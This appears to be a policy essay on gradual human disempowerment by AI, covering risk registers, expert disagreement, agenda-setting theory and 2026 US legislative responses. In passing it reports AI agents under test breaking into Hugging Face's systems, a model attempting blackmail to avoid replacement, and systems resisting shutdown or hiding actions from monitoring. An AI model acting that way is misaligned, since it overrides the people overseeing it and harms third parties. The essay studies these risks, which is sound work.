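The UK government distinguishes acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, from chronic risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. Gradual disempowerment fits the definition of a chronic risk well, and the government gives AI as an example of one, alongside climate change and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs.

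The UK government assesses chronic risks in their own document, the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. It gives them no probability scores because it considers the usual probabilistic assessments less effective for systemic, enduring dangers. Officials instead reviewed the literature, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks contribute to one another. They suggest that organisations using the analysis consider consequences up to 20 years ahead and beyond.

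The method suits the problem, but the chapter on AI concentrates on bias, disinformation, crime, cyber attacks and jobs, and doesn't mention loss of control, whether active or passive. Parts of the argument for gradual disempowerment do appear. The chapter notes that automation could reduce income tax receipts and that AI may deskill some roles. A separate chapter on large technology companies warns that a few of them could threaten to relocate unless governments gave them low taxes and light regulation, which could weaken governmental control. The chapters don't connect these points. The passage on tax, for instance, discusses lost revenue but doesn't mention that relying on income tax is one reason a state heeds its citizens.

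In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios of AI loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government already treated AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science and technology department kept its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Jarvis did not say whether the scenarios covered passive loss of control.

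The July edition added seven new risks. Defence Online (2026) highlighted interference in Britain's democratic process and a range of cyber threats, and reported that AI is speeding up cyber attacks. None of the seven is about losing control of AI. Officials who update the register must now show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, so AI enters the register mainly as something that makes a familiar emergency more likely. A slow loss of human influence that never caused an emergency would have no obvious place there. Leaving it out is reasonable, since the register exists to plan for emergencies, but a busy minister may look only at the chart, where an unscored danger can't appear beside floods and pandemics.

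### How far experts disagree, and about what

Experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe range from practically zero to 99%. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, attributes the low estimate to the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the high one to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI to find out why experts disagree.

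Their opinions formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. Other respondents saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The split was not simply between worried and unworried respondents, because 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have believed both.

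The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that advocates should start by explaining the basic concepts. That may help, but concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. About one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the survey is better evidence of which opinions occur together than of how common they are.

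Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement over loss of control to three questions: what future AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Gradual disempowerment depends much less on how the systems tend to behave than on the other two. Someone who is sure that AI will always obey has good reason to dismiss the risk of a robot uprising, but not the risk that staff at a benefits office will stop checking the decisions an AI makes. Being able to switch a system off also helps little if nobody can take over its work.

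None of the nine statements in Field's survey was about a gradual loss of influence, so the famous percentages don't estimate that risk. Quoting them in a briefing on gradual disempowerment would mislead officials, whether the aim was to show that the risk is high or that it is low.

### What the February 2026 finding covered, and what came later

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.), published on 3 February 2026, found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control, a finding officials could quote as reassurance. AI agents still failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. But the report drew on evidence published before December 2025, and it noted that the length of task agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so the finding was likely to become outdated quickly.

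Later assessments were less reassuring. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up, published a preliminary report. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the panel found that the world lacked reliable methods for keeping highly autonomous systems under control. The panel also said there were no scientific guarantees that agents would follow their instructions.

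On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on AI agents that, while OpenAI was testing them, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. In the panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that all three were now present together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat uncertainty as a sign that these systems would remain controllable.

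*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* sounds more cautious, and it covers older systems. It graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability, and the review explicitly warns against reading it as "unlikely". Many of the experiments had produced worrying results in artificial settings, and the reviewers could not tell whether the same behaviour would appear in ordinary use.

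Since September 2026, the reassuring sentence from February has been out of date as a description of current AI. But all these findings are about active loss of control. They provide little evidence about whether people are voluntarily giving up oversight, which can happen even when software has no advanced abilities, so even in February the sentence did not apply to gradual disempowerment.

### The evidence dilemma

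A government that acts early on AI may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that can be hard to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. The UN panel's July report, as summarised in UN India's *AI explained*, adds that the technology may have changed by the time enough data exist to justify a regulation. Governments and other bodies have produced more than 40 frameworks and sets of guidelines for AI, but rarely test whether they work.

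A minister could cite sound early research on employment to justify either waiting or acting. Bengio and colleagues describe studies from Denmark and the United States that found no effect of AI on overall employment, which would support waiting. Other studies would support acting, because they found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs.

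The dilemma is worse for gradual disempowerment than for most risks from AI. A company can test whether a model will help someone make a weapon before releasing it, but nobody can test in advance whether a country will still be able to reverse its dependence on AI in 2045. People would have conclusive proof that their loss of influence was permanent only after they had tried to regain it and failed.

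*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* suggests that regulators should allow for differences in how hard risks are to study. Risks with complicated causes will look less well supported than equally dangerous risks with simple ones, so a uniform standard of proof would favour the simple ones. Adjusting the standard is fair, but it could also protect a bad theory, since anyone with weak evidence can say that their danger is unusually hard to study. Advocates can reduce that problem by stating in advance what they expect to see if they are right and what would change their minds.

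### The case for acting before the chance is known

The argument for acting now has three premises. The first is that a modest chance of a very large harm can matter more than a near certainty of a small one, because expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its chance. The second is that a government that loses human expertise it needs may be unable to get it back, which is worse than wasting money on expertise it turns out not to need. The third is that if a government will know more in five years, it is worth spending something now to keep its options open until then. The third premise holds only if waiting brings information and somebody is prepared to act on it.

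The example of a benefits office, again with invented figures, shows how the premises work together. Keeping 50 experienced caseworkers after automation costs £3 million a year, or £15 million over five years. If the office dismisses them and the software turns out to be systematically wrong, compensating claimants and rebuilding the team costs £400 million. If keeping the team would prevent that whole loss, it is worthwhile when the chance of the failure over five years is above 3.75% (15 divided by 400). If it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles to 7.5%. The minister needs to know only whether the chance is probably above the threshold, not its exact value. If the software proves reliable, the office can still let the team go in year six.

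Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can normally justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or a tested theory, but neither exists for this risk. They have to rely on personal judgement, and there is no track record showing whose judgement about unprecedented events is good. A government that restricts people's freedom needs to give reasons those people could accept, which an estimate based on intuition does not provide.

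This is a convincing criticism of the numbers. Averaging estimates of zero and 99% would not produce knowledge. But a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgement that the chance is too low to matter. The benefits office can manage with a rough comparison because it has experience of software failures and knows what its staff cost. Nobody can calculate a threshold for a whole society in the same way. The objection is therefore much stronger against sweeping restrictions justified by a probability of catastrophe than against modest measures justified by things officials can already see. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour making society more resilient, which helps whichever forecast is right.

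Relying on expected loss can also lead to extreme conclusions. If the harm is vast enough, multiplying it by even a one-in-a-billion chance gives a large number, which seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Anyone could invent such a danger and demand money to prevent it. The same arithmetic can also be used to oppose slowing AI down, because a slowdown has some tiny chance of delaying a medicine that humanity turns out to need.

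This objection is fair against advocates who say that "even a minuscule chance" is enough. But the case for taking gradual disempowerment seriously doesn't have to rest on a minuscule chance, because the early steps are under way and the middle steps are matters of ordinary political dispute. Governments also take proportionate measures against unlikely dangers. The UK government, for example, rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic, and advises critical sites to have working backup generators. The value of a measure depends on how much it reduces the danger for what it costs, so an enormous harm can't by itself justify an ineffective measure.

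Precaution can also do harm. Automation might give a disabled claimant a correct decision in a day instead of four months, and each month of delay would then hurt people while the danger remains uncertain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits. Regulation can also be hard to undo, so irreversibility can be a reason against acting as well as for it. Rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would strengthen those companies, which would work against the aim of protecting everyone else's influence. Regulators also have limited attention, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* warns them not to take resources from risks with stronger evidence.

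Supporters of precaution can answer much of this by choosing measures that delay few benefits and that a later government can drop. For example, a ministry can automate its decisions but keep enough trained staff to take them back, and parliament can give a new rule an expiry date, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it works. These measures still have drawbacks, but they are limited. The UN News report on the panel's July findings quotes the UN Secretary-General telling governments "do not wait", arguing that they and their people will have less say the further AI advances without shared rules. That is good advice for limited, reversible measures, even if a government thinks the worst outcome is unlikely. On present evidence, gradual disempowerment alone does not justify a general halt to automation, although somebody who also fears a sudden takeover may have other grounds for one.

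## Why slow changes seldom reach the political agenda

A government can accept that cheap, reversible precautions are worth taking and still never take them, because ministers and legislators don't have time to address every problem. Political scientists have long studied why only some problems get their attention. Three ideas from this work help explain what happens when control is lost gradually, with no clear starting date: John Kingdon's account of how problems become linked to solutions, Thomas Birkland's work on sudden shocks, and the creeping crisis, a concept from Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard. All three can be tested against events in the United States, where Congress faced a series of alarms about AI between July and December 2026.

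### Problems, solutions and the right moment

Kingdon set out his model in a 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it as three streams. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of leadership and the public mood. Occasionally a policy window opens, a short period in which someone can bring the three streams together. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon's warning that people who miss a window "must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along".

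Officials often notice a problem through an indicator, such as the employment rate or the crime rate. According to the chapter, extreme fluctuations in an indicator suggest trouble ahead. The automated benefits office would probably not produce such fluctuations. If its clerks properly read 95% of files this year, 90% next year and 85% the year after, no year would look alarming compared with the one before, and the ministry may not be tracking the percentage.

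On this account, gradual disempowerment should stall in the problem stream. It should also struggle in the policy stream, because a committee can't vote on "keep society able to steer itself". But the model suggests that an advocate could get around this by preparing a modest proposal, such as a rule that ministries must keep trained staff, and waiting for some other problem to open a policy window. If a welfare computer system failed, for example, a legislator could vote for that rule without accepting the larger argument.

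Kingdon's model is better at explaining than at predicting, because any proposal's success or failure can be attributed afterwards to whether the streams met. It does make one testable claim, that proposals tend to exist before the events that get them noticed.

### Focusing events

A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most changed which issues dominated their field. These events could also mobilize interest groups, which often tried either to widen the issue or to contain it.

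*Disaster Politics and Agenda Setting* (Mowl, 2005) gives the usual definition of a focusing event. It is rare and sudden, it causes or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at the same time. A slow handover to AI meets hardly any of these conditions. The last one matters because it prevents officials from delaying the news, as a minister might otherwise do after an oil spill. When a ministry is losing its expertise, the officials best placed to notice are often the ones who automated its work, and they have little reason to announce the loss.

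Kingdon himself used the term "focusing event" more loosely, to include powerful symbols and a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad and that later research has mostly kept to sudden, unpredictable events. Gradual disempowerment has almost no focusing events of its own under the narrower definition, but it could have many small ones under Kingdon's. For instance, a minister might ask why a constituent's claim failed and find that nobody in the department could explain it.

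Automated administration can cause a scandal, as it did when false fraud accusations against Dutch benefits claimants led the cabinet to resign in January 2021. But the government fell because thousands of families had been harmed. A ministry that paid everyone correctly but could no longer explain its own decisions would have received much less press coverage.

### Creeping crises

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time and space, with no clear beginning or end. Precursor events give early signs of it, attention to it varies, and the authorities never deal with it adequately. The definition separates how dangerous a threat has become from how much attention it gets. People tend to confuse the two, but either can rise while the other falls.

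Political attention to a slow-moving problem often follows a single death. American politicians avoided talking about AIDS for years, and the Reagan administration began to treat it as a full-blown crisis only after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985. Dutch experts had long warned that organised crime was growing more violent and corrupting public institutions. Politicians called for a broad response in September 2019, the day after the assassination of the lawyer Derk Wiersum in front of his Amsterdam house.

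Three of the paper's observations apply to AI. First, treating a symptom can draw attention away from the cause. If a benefits system wrongly stopped 4,000 payments, the ministry would apologise, repay the money and correct the software. People would then consider the matter closed, although the clerks would be no more able to do the work themselves. Second, a society can recognise a threat and decide to live with it because too many people value whatever produces it. Boin and colleagues give cheap antibiotics and big data as examples, and quick, cheap public services could easily become another. Third, officials may avoid a slow problem because taking it up would draw attention to their earlier neglect.

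The concept of a creeping crisis gives some reason for optimism, since a slow threat leaves time to act. But it can't show that a threat is real, and governments also ignore many supposed threats because they are unfounded. Boin and colleagues leave the question of how to identify a creeping crisis in advance to further research. Someone who thinks votes and property will keep giving people influence can agree with everything in their paper and still deny that gradual disempowerment is a creeping crisis.

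### What happened in the United States

The first alarm was the July break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. It was close to a textbook focusing event because it was sudden, harmed an identifiable victim, and suggested worse to come. On its own, it brought awareness, the first of the five stages of government attention, but did not lead to a remedy.

On 23 July two members of the House of Representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office gave two reasons for the bill, the break-in and a pair of Anthropic models that the Commerce Department had restricted because of their hacking abilities. The bill amounts to public recognition, the second stage. Its text is dated 13 July, though, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill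 switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) places the agents' escape in the week before the introduction. Unless the sponsors heard about the escape very early, they had written much of the bill before the event they used to explain it, as Kingdon would expect.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident". These incidents would include an AI system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They would also include unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage.

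None of this would apply to the benefits office, where the software does what the ministry wants. It might not even have applied to the break-in, because the definition excludes "structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test. A lawyer could argue, however, that a test stops being one when the agents enter another company's systems.

One part of the bill comes closer to addressing gradual loss of control. The Secretary would have to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move an operation that depends on the AI to a backup or an earlier version. If hospitals and payment systems have come to rely on a model, a government may have the power to shut it down but not dare to use it. The government could use that power if trained people were able to take over the model's work, but the bill doesn't require anyone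 to keep such staff.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further on 3 September, when they announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. This was also public recognition, and the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relied heavily on the July break-in.

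Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives a definition with two halves. The first concerns active loss of control and includes any AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing the US government. The second covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and it would do more about gradual loss of control, perhaps by accident. Without such AI, employers could not replace people in most roles, so the ban would prevent a predicted change on which the whole argument for gradual disempowerment depends. It would do less about offices that already had good enough software, because the bill pauses the development of advanced AI and leaves existing systems in use.

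A few days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused his employer and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, publicly agreed and wrote that AI could kill all humans. According to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), members of Congress who seldom joined debates on AI called for new rules, and the warnings drew a broader reaction than earlier ones from staff at the two companies.

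At this point, loss of control reached the agenda, the third stage. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes plans for a Senate subcommittee investigation of the break-in and a closed-door briefing for lawmakers. It also cites a report that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated a safety bill by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. But according to Reuters, Thune had said in July, weeks before the resignation, that work on the bill was already long under way, so here again the proposal seems to have come before the event.

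The response to Coxon fits Kingdon's broad idea of a focusing event better than Birkland's narrow one, because a resignation isn't a disaster. It is hard to say how much the warning would have achieved without the break-in, which had already made it believable.

The warnings came with no single remedy. The most general proposal came on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of rival companies agreed. Slower development, even if adopted for other reasons, would help somewhat against gradual disempowerment by giving institutions more time to adapt. The politics stream was less favourable. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that President Trump called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax", that the Speaker of the House said legislation could not be rushed,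 and that the House had one week left before its break for the midterm elections. The companies' leaders signed an accord with Trump that month, but it was voluntary.

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. He had already introduced the bill and planned to reintroduce it in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). The speech came closer to gradual disempowerment than anything else in this sequence, because it named threats to jobs and to democratic institutions. But he presented these as separate harms, less serious than extinction, and did not argue that people who lose their jobs might also lose influence over the state. He still proposed the ban and the pause as the remedy. The speech did not take the issue beyond public recognition, and two days later AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing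 AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain.

### How well the three ideas fit

Birkland's findings fit this case best, because a sudden event changed what Congress discussed and groups tried to widen or contain the issue. ControlAI, a campaign group, praised the Kill Switch Act and in the same statement asked for more work on the risk of human extinction, while Trump tried to dismiss the issue altogether.

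The event also influenced the creation of the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members launched in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the caucus will help to draft bills and act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. A system that works as intended would never trigger that response, even if its users were forgetting how to do without it.

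Committee jurisdictions are another obstacle, largely unrelated to shocks. A bipartisan AI package was split into eleven bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The bills sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in July, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none had reached the House floor. Gradual disempowerment involves tax, employment, elections, defence and the media, so it would probably cross even more jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction.

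Two cases suggest that legislation can address slow changes without a shock. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier bill that covered only the largest models, but whose definition of risk included slow harms such as serious erosions of civil liberties and competition, as well as loss of control. Data centres spread over several years without any one disaster, yet in November 2026 voters passed more than 40 measures to restrict them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A change in who really makes a ministry's decisions is harder to oppose because, unlike a data centre, it has no address and no planning meeting where people can fight it.

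The American record is consistent with all three accounts, but it doesn't prove that slowness kept gradual disempowerment off Congress's agenda. Legislators may instead find the argument about it weaker than the one about rogue agents. Half a year of one country's politics is too little evidence to separate the two explanations.

### A slow threat that reached governments

Antimicrobial resistance makes a better comparison, because almost nobody disputes that it is real. Heavy or careless use of antibiotics favours bacteria that can survive them. Boin and colleagues list resistance as a creeping crisis. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about it in his Nobel lecture in 1945. In 1969 an official British committee recommended limits on antibiotics in animal feed, and in 1998 a House of Lords committee reported on resistance. Heads of government still treated it as a specialist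 subject.

That changed in under four years. In March 2013 Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer, called resistance a catastrophic threat and asked the government to put it on the national risk register. The 2015 register included it, with an estimate that a widespread outbreak might kill around 80,000 people. The prime minister, David Cameron, also asked the economist Jim O'Neill to lead a review. O'Neill's team estimated that resistant infections killed 700,000 people a year. They projected 10 million deaths a year by 2050, more than cancer caused at the time of the review, and $100 trillion in lost output. In September 2016, 71 years after Fleming's lecture, the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on resistance and adopted a declaration.

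The action that followed was real but patchy. Britain paid for laboratories in poorer countries to track resistance, and sales of antibiotics for its farm animals fell by more than half between 2014 and 2022. The 2016 declaration set no target for reducing deaths, and governments didn't agree on one, a 10% cut by 2030, until 2024. One of the firmest measures, the European Union's ban on using antibiotics to make livestock grow faster, took effect in 2006, seven years before Davies's report. Governments can therefore take binding action on part of a problem before presidents discuss the whole of it.

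Governments usually act on a threat after a disaster, but between 2013 and 2016 a respected official and an economist's very large estimate of future deaths got them to act on drug-resistant infections without one. The estimate was shaky. Critics said at the time that the data were too thin to support it, and a 2024 forecast in *The Lancet* put deaths directly caused by resistant bacteria at about 1.9 million a year in 2050. Part of the gap arises because O'Neill's figure also covered HIV and malaria. His estimate got governments to act on a real problem, but the existence of the threat from AI is still disputed, and a figure five times too high could ruin its credibility.

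Advocates of action on gradual disempowerment could copy some of the approach taken to antibiotic resistance. They could look for an official whose position gives the warning weight, describe the danger in terms a finance ministry uses, and press for narrow rules before anyone has accepted the broad case. They would find it much harder to produce comparable figures. Laboratories can test whether a drug still kills a bacterium and hospitals can count deaths, but no such test exists for whether a parliament still directs its civil service. Many people would also prefer an automated benefits office to the one it replaced, whereas nobody considers a resistant infection an improvement.

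Gradual disempowerment could also weaken the experts and officials a government would need in order to respond. Resistance did not weaken the people who warned about it, and Davies had a staff, a budget and access to ministers throughout.

### Whether attention to crises makes things worse

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a theoretical workshop paper, argues that chasing visible crises is itself a way people lose control, and the main one once AI systems can match people at most work. Systems that select information to hold attention would promote whatever is most dramatic. Governments would respond to that, and analysts who might have studied slower dangers would move to emergencies or leave. With less expertise of its own, a government would hand more decisions to AI. The values built into those systems would then become hard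 to change, because too few people able to challenge them would remain.

The paper expresses the loss of expertise in an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is

Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ × (1 − δDₜ − αUₜ).

Here C is the human capacity to question and change an AI system's recommendations, and D is the share of decisions people have delegated. U is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. A ministry that delegates half its decisions and whose staff keep using the capacity would lose 4% of what remains each year, and half its initial capacity in about 17 years. A ministry that delegates every decision and leaves the capacity unused would lose 17% a year, and half its initial capacity in under four years.

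Sahoo reports that capacity falls past the point of recovery after 15 to 20 years on these settings, 40 to 50 on the mildest and 8 to 12 on the harshest. Sahoo takes the shared outcome as a sign that the result is robust. But most of it comes from the assumption that nothing adds capacity, such as training or recruitment, so any steady amount of delegation must eventually deplete it. For the same reason, the equation can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under the paper's preferred reforms.

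Sahoo's historical evidence is US federal spending on prevention, which he estimates fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. The paper describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of all federal spending. That can't be right, because the whole budget was well over $2 trillion in 2007. The percentages fit if they are shares of prevention and crisis spending combined. The figures also come from one country and depend on what was counted as prevention. They may show that crises crowd out prevention, but they are weak evidence about AI, because most of the period came before AI could do much government work.

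The suggestion worth keeping is that attention is limited, since an analyst who investigates a break-in isn't studying how a ministry is changing. But money for incidents could also help governments notice slow changes, because it would pay for people who understand AI and have the authority to ask questions about it, and governments have few of them. Whether it helped would depend largely on what they asked. Under a reporting law that covered only malfunctions, analysts would learn only about malfunctions, but they would also track the slow change if the law made agencies state how many of their staff could still do the work with the system switched off.

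## What governments stand to gain from handing decisions to AI

A law requiring agencies to count the staff who could still work without AI would help only if somebody in government wanted to know the answer, and governments have some reasons not to. A minister who automates a benefits office gets faster decisions and a smaller wage bill within a few years, and depends less on officials who might object to an order. The clerks lose influence early, but for a long time the software does what the minister wants, so the minister loses influence late, if at all. The minister will probably have left the job by the time the department can't manage without the software.

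These gains make it awkward to warn a government about gradual disempowerment. Tobacco is a closer parallel than flooding, which benefits no minister. Finance ministries were collecting a great deal of tax on tobacco while doctors were warning them about it. Governments did eventually act on smoking, but they took decades.

### What voters reward

Elections could correct for this if voters rewarded politicians for taking precautions. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether US voters do. Natural disasters are a useful test because politicians don't choose where they happen, which makes it easier to separate voters' reaction to the damage from their reaction to what the government did about it.

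The two researchers matched federal spending in each county with the vote for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They distinguished relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They compared each county with itself over time, adjusting for national swings.

If a county's disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, although it was much better value. Each dollar of it prevented an estimated $7 of damage within a single four-year cycle. If interest is 4% and depreciation 6% a year, the saving in each later cycle is worth about a third less than in the one before, and the total comes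 to about $15. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't show voters to be especially short-sighted, since relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Payments to individuals won votes, but collective relief such as clearing debris did not. Keeping trained caseworkers in reserve is also a collective benefit, with no payment to individuals. A politician might win more votes with a precaution that people can use themselves, such as a right to have a human decide their claim again. The study can't confirm this, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

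Gasper and Reeves (2011) studied elections for governor and president from 1970 to 2006 and found that voters punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded far more strongly to how officials acted. This is encouraging about voters in general, but less so for gradual disempowerment, which may never produce a short crisis in which voters can see officials act well or badly.

### Cheaper and faster administration

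Abu Dhabi has gone further than most governments in stating its goals for automation. Its digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 commits 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to automating all government processes and making its government the first in the world to run on AI throughout.

Britain has moved more cautiously. UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) reports that officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) met Anthropic in December 2024 to discuss AI agents in public services, while the chancellor was looking to automation to make the state more efficient. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help it build and pilot an assistant for its website, starting with advice for jobseekers.

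When an AI assistant explains the rules to a jobseeker, officials still decide the claim, as in the early steps in the benefits office. Automating a whole process can hand that decision to AI. Neither programme is evidence that anyone has lost control, and both could do people a lot of good.

If a ministry replaces 200 caseworkers with software, the saving appears in its next budget. The ministry also becomes less able to decide claims without the software, but no budget has a line for that loss. A finance ministry comparing two plans will therefore see the whole benefit of automation and only some of the drawbacks, even if everyone involved is honest and competent.

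### Rivalry with China

In June 2025 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which deals with competition with the CCP, held a hearing on AI. The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened it by describing a new Cold War with AI at its centre. The title of the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), ends with "Why U.S. AI Must Lead".

Loss of control came up surprisingly often. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said that nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told members that the country was in one race with China for economic and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to test for loss of control,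 and for narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems looked imminent.

The same witnesses wanted the government to use more AI. Beall called for removing the bureaucratic barriers that kept it from soldiers and intelligence officers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which one of the company's models attempted blackmail to avoid being replaced, then recommended faster deployment across federal agencies. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that advice, but it is consistent with his warning if the danger is AI that disobeys, since a government can test its systems thoroughly and then rely on them as much as it likes. Under gradual disempowerment, that much reliance is itself the problem, however thoroughly the systems are tested.

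Representative Dusty Johnson asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down. "Absolutely," replied Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist. Clark had just argued the opposite, saying that airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars. That argument holds for dangers the buyer cares about. A ministry buying benefits software will pay extra for fewer mistakes, but it has little reason to pay extra to keep its clerks in practice.

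Two remarks at the hearing came close to describing a gradual loss of control. Mahnken worried that China's armed forces would "let the algorithms do the deciding for them", whereas Americans kept people central to their decisions. He treated this as a Chinese weakness. If it turned out to be a strength, American commanders would face severe pressure to copy it. In the final exchange, Representative Ro Khanna asked about jobs, and Beall said he feared a future in which people were unemployable as well as unemployed. He distrusted promises of a universal basic income and thought such a society would end in the gulag.

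*Washington is waking up to AGI*, the newsletter Transformer's account of the hearing, describes the emphasis on beating China as unsurprising but the attention to safety as something that would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. Nathaniel Moran, one of the members who asked about dangerous thresholds that day, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act thirteen months later. Appeals to rivalry with China can evidently get a warning about rogue AI heard in Congress, but they are poorly suited to a warning about gradual disempowerment, because the obvious remedies involve keeping people in jobs that a rival may be automating.

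### Who gets to see ministers

The British government publishes records of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and DSIT, the lead department on AI, publishes its own list every quarter. lgonza and a co-author reviewed the records from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings, 314 of them at DSIT. Industry participants at DSIT outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry participants combined.

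The compilers had an interest in the result. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with the campaign group ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had the chance to comment on their draft, which recommends giving ControlAI more money. The compilers disclose this, and anyone can check their count against the official lists.

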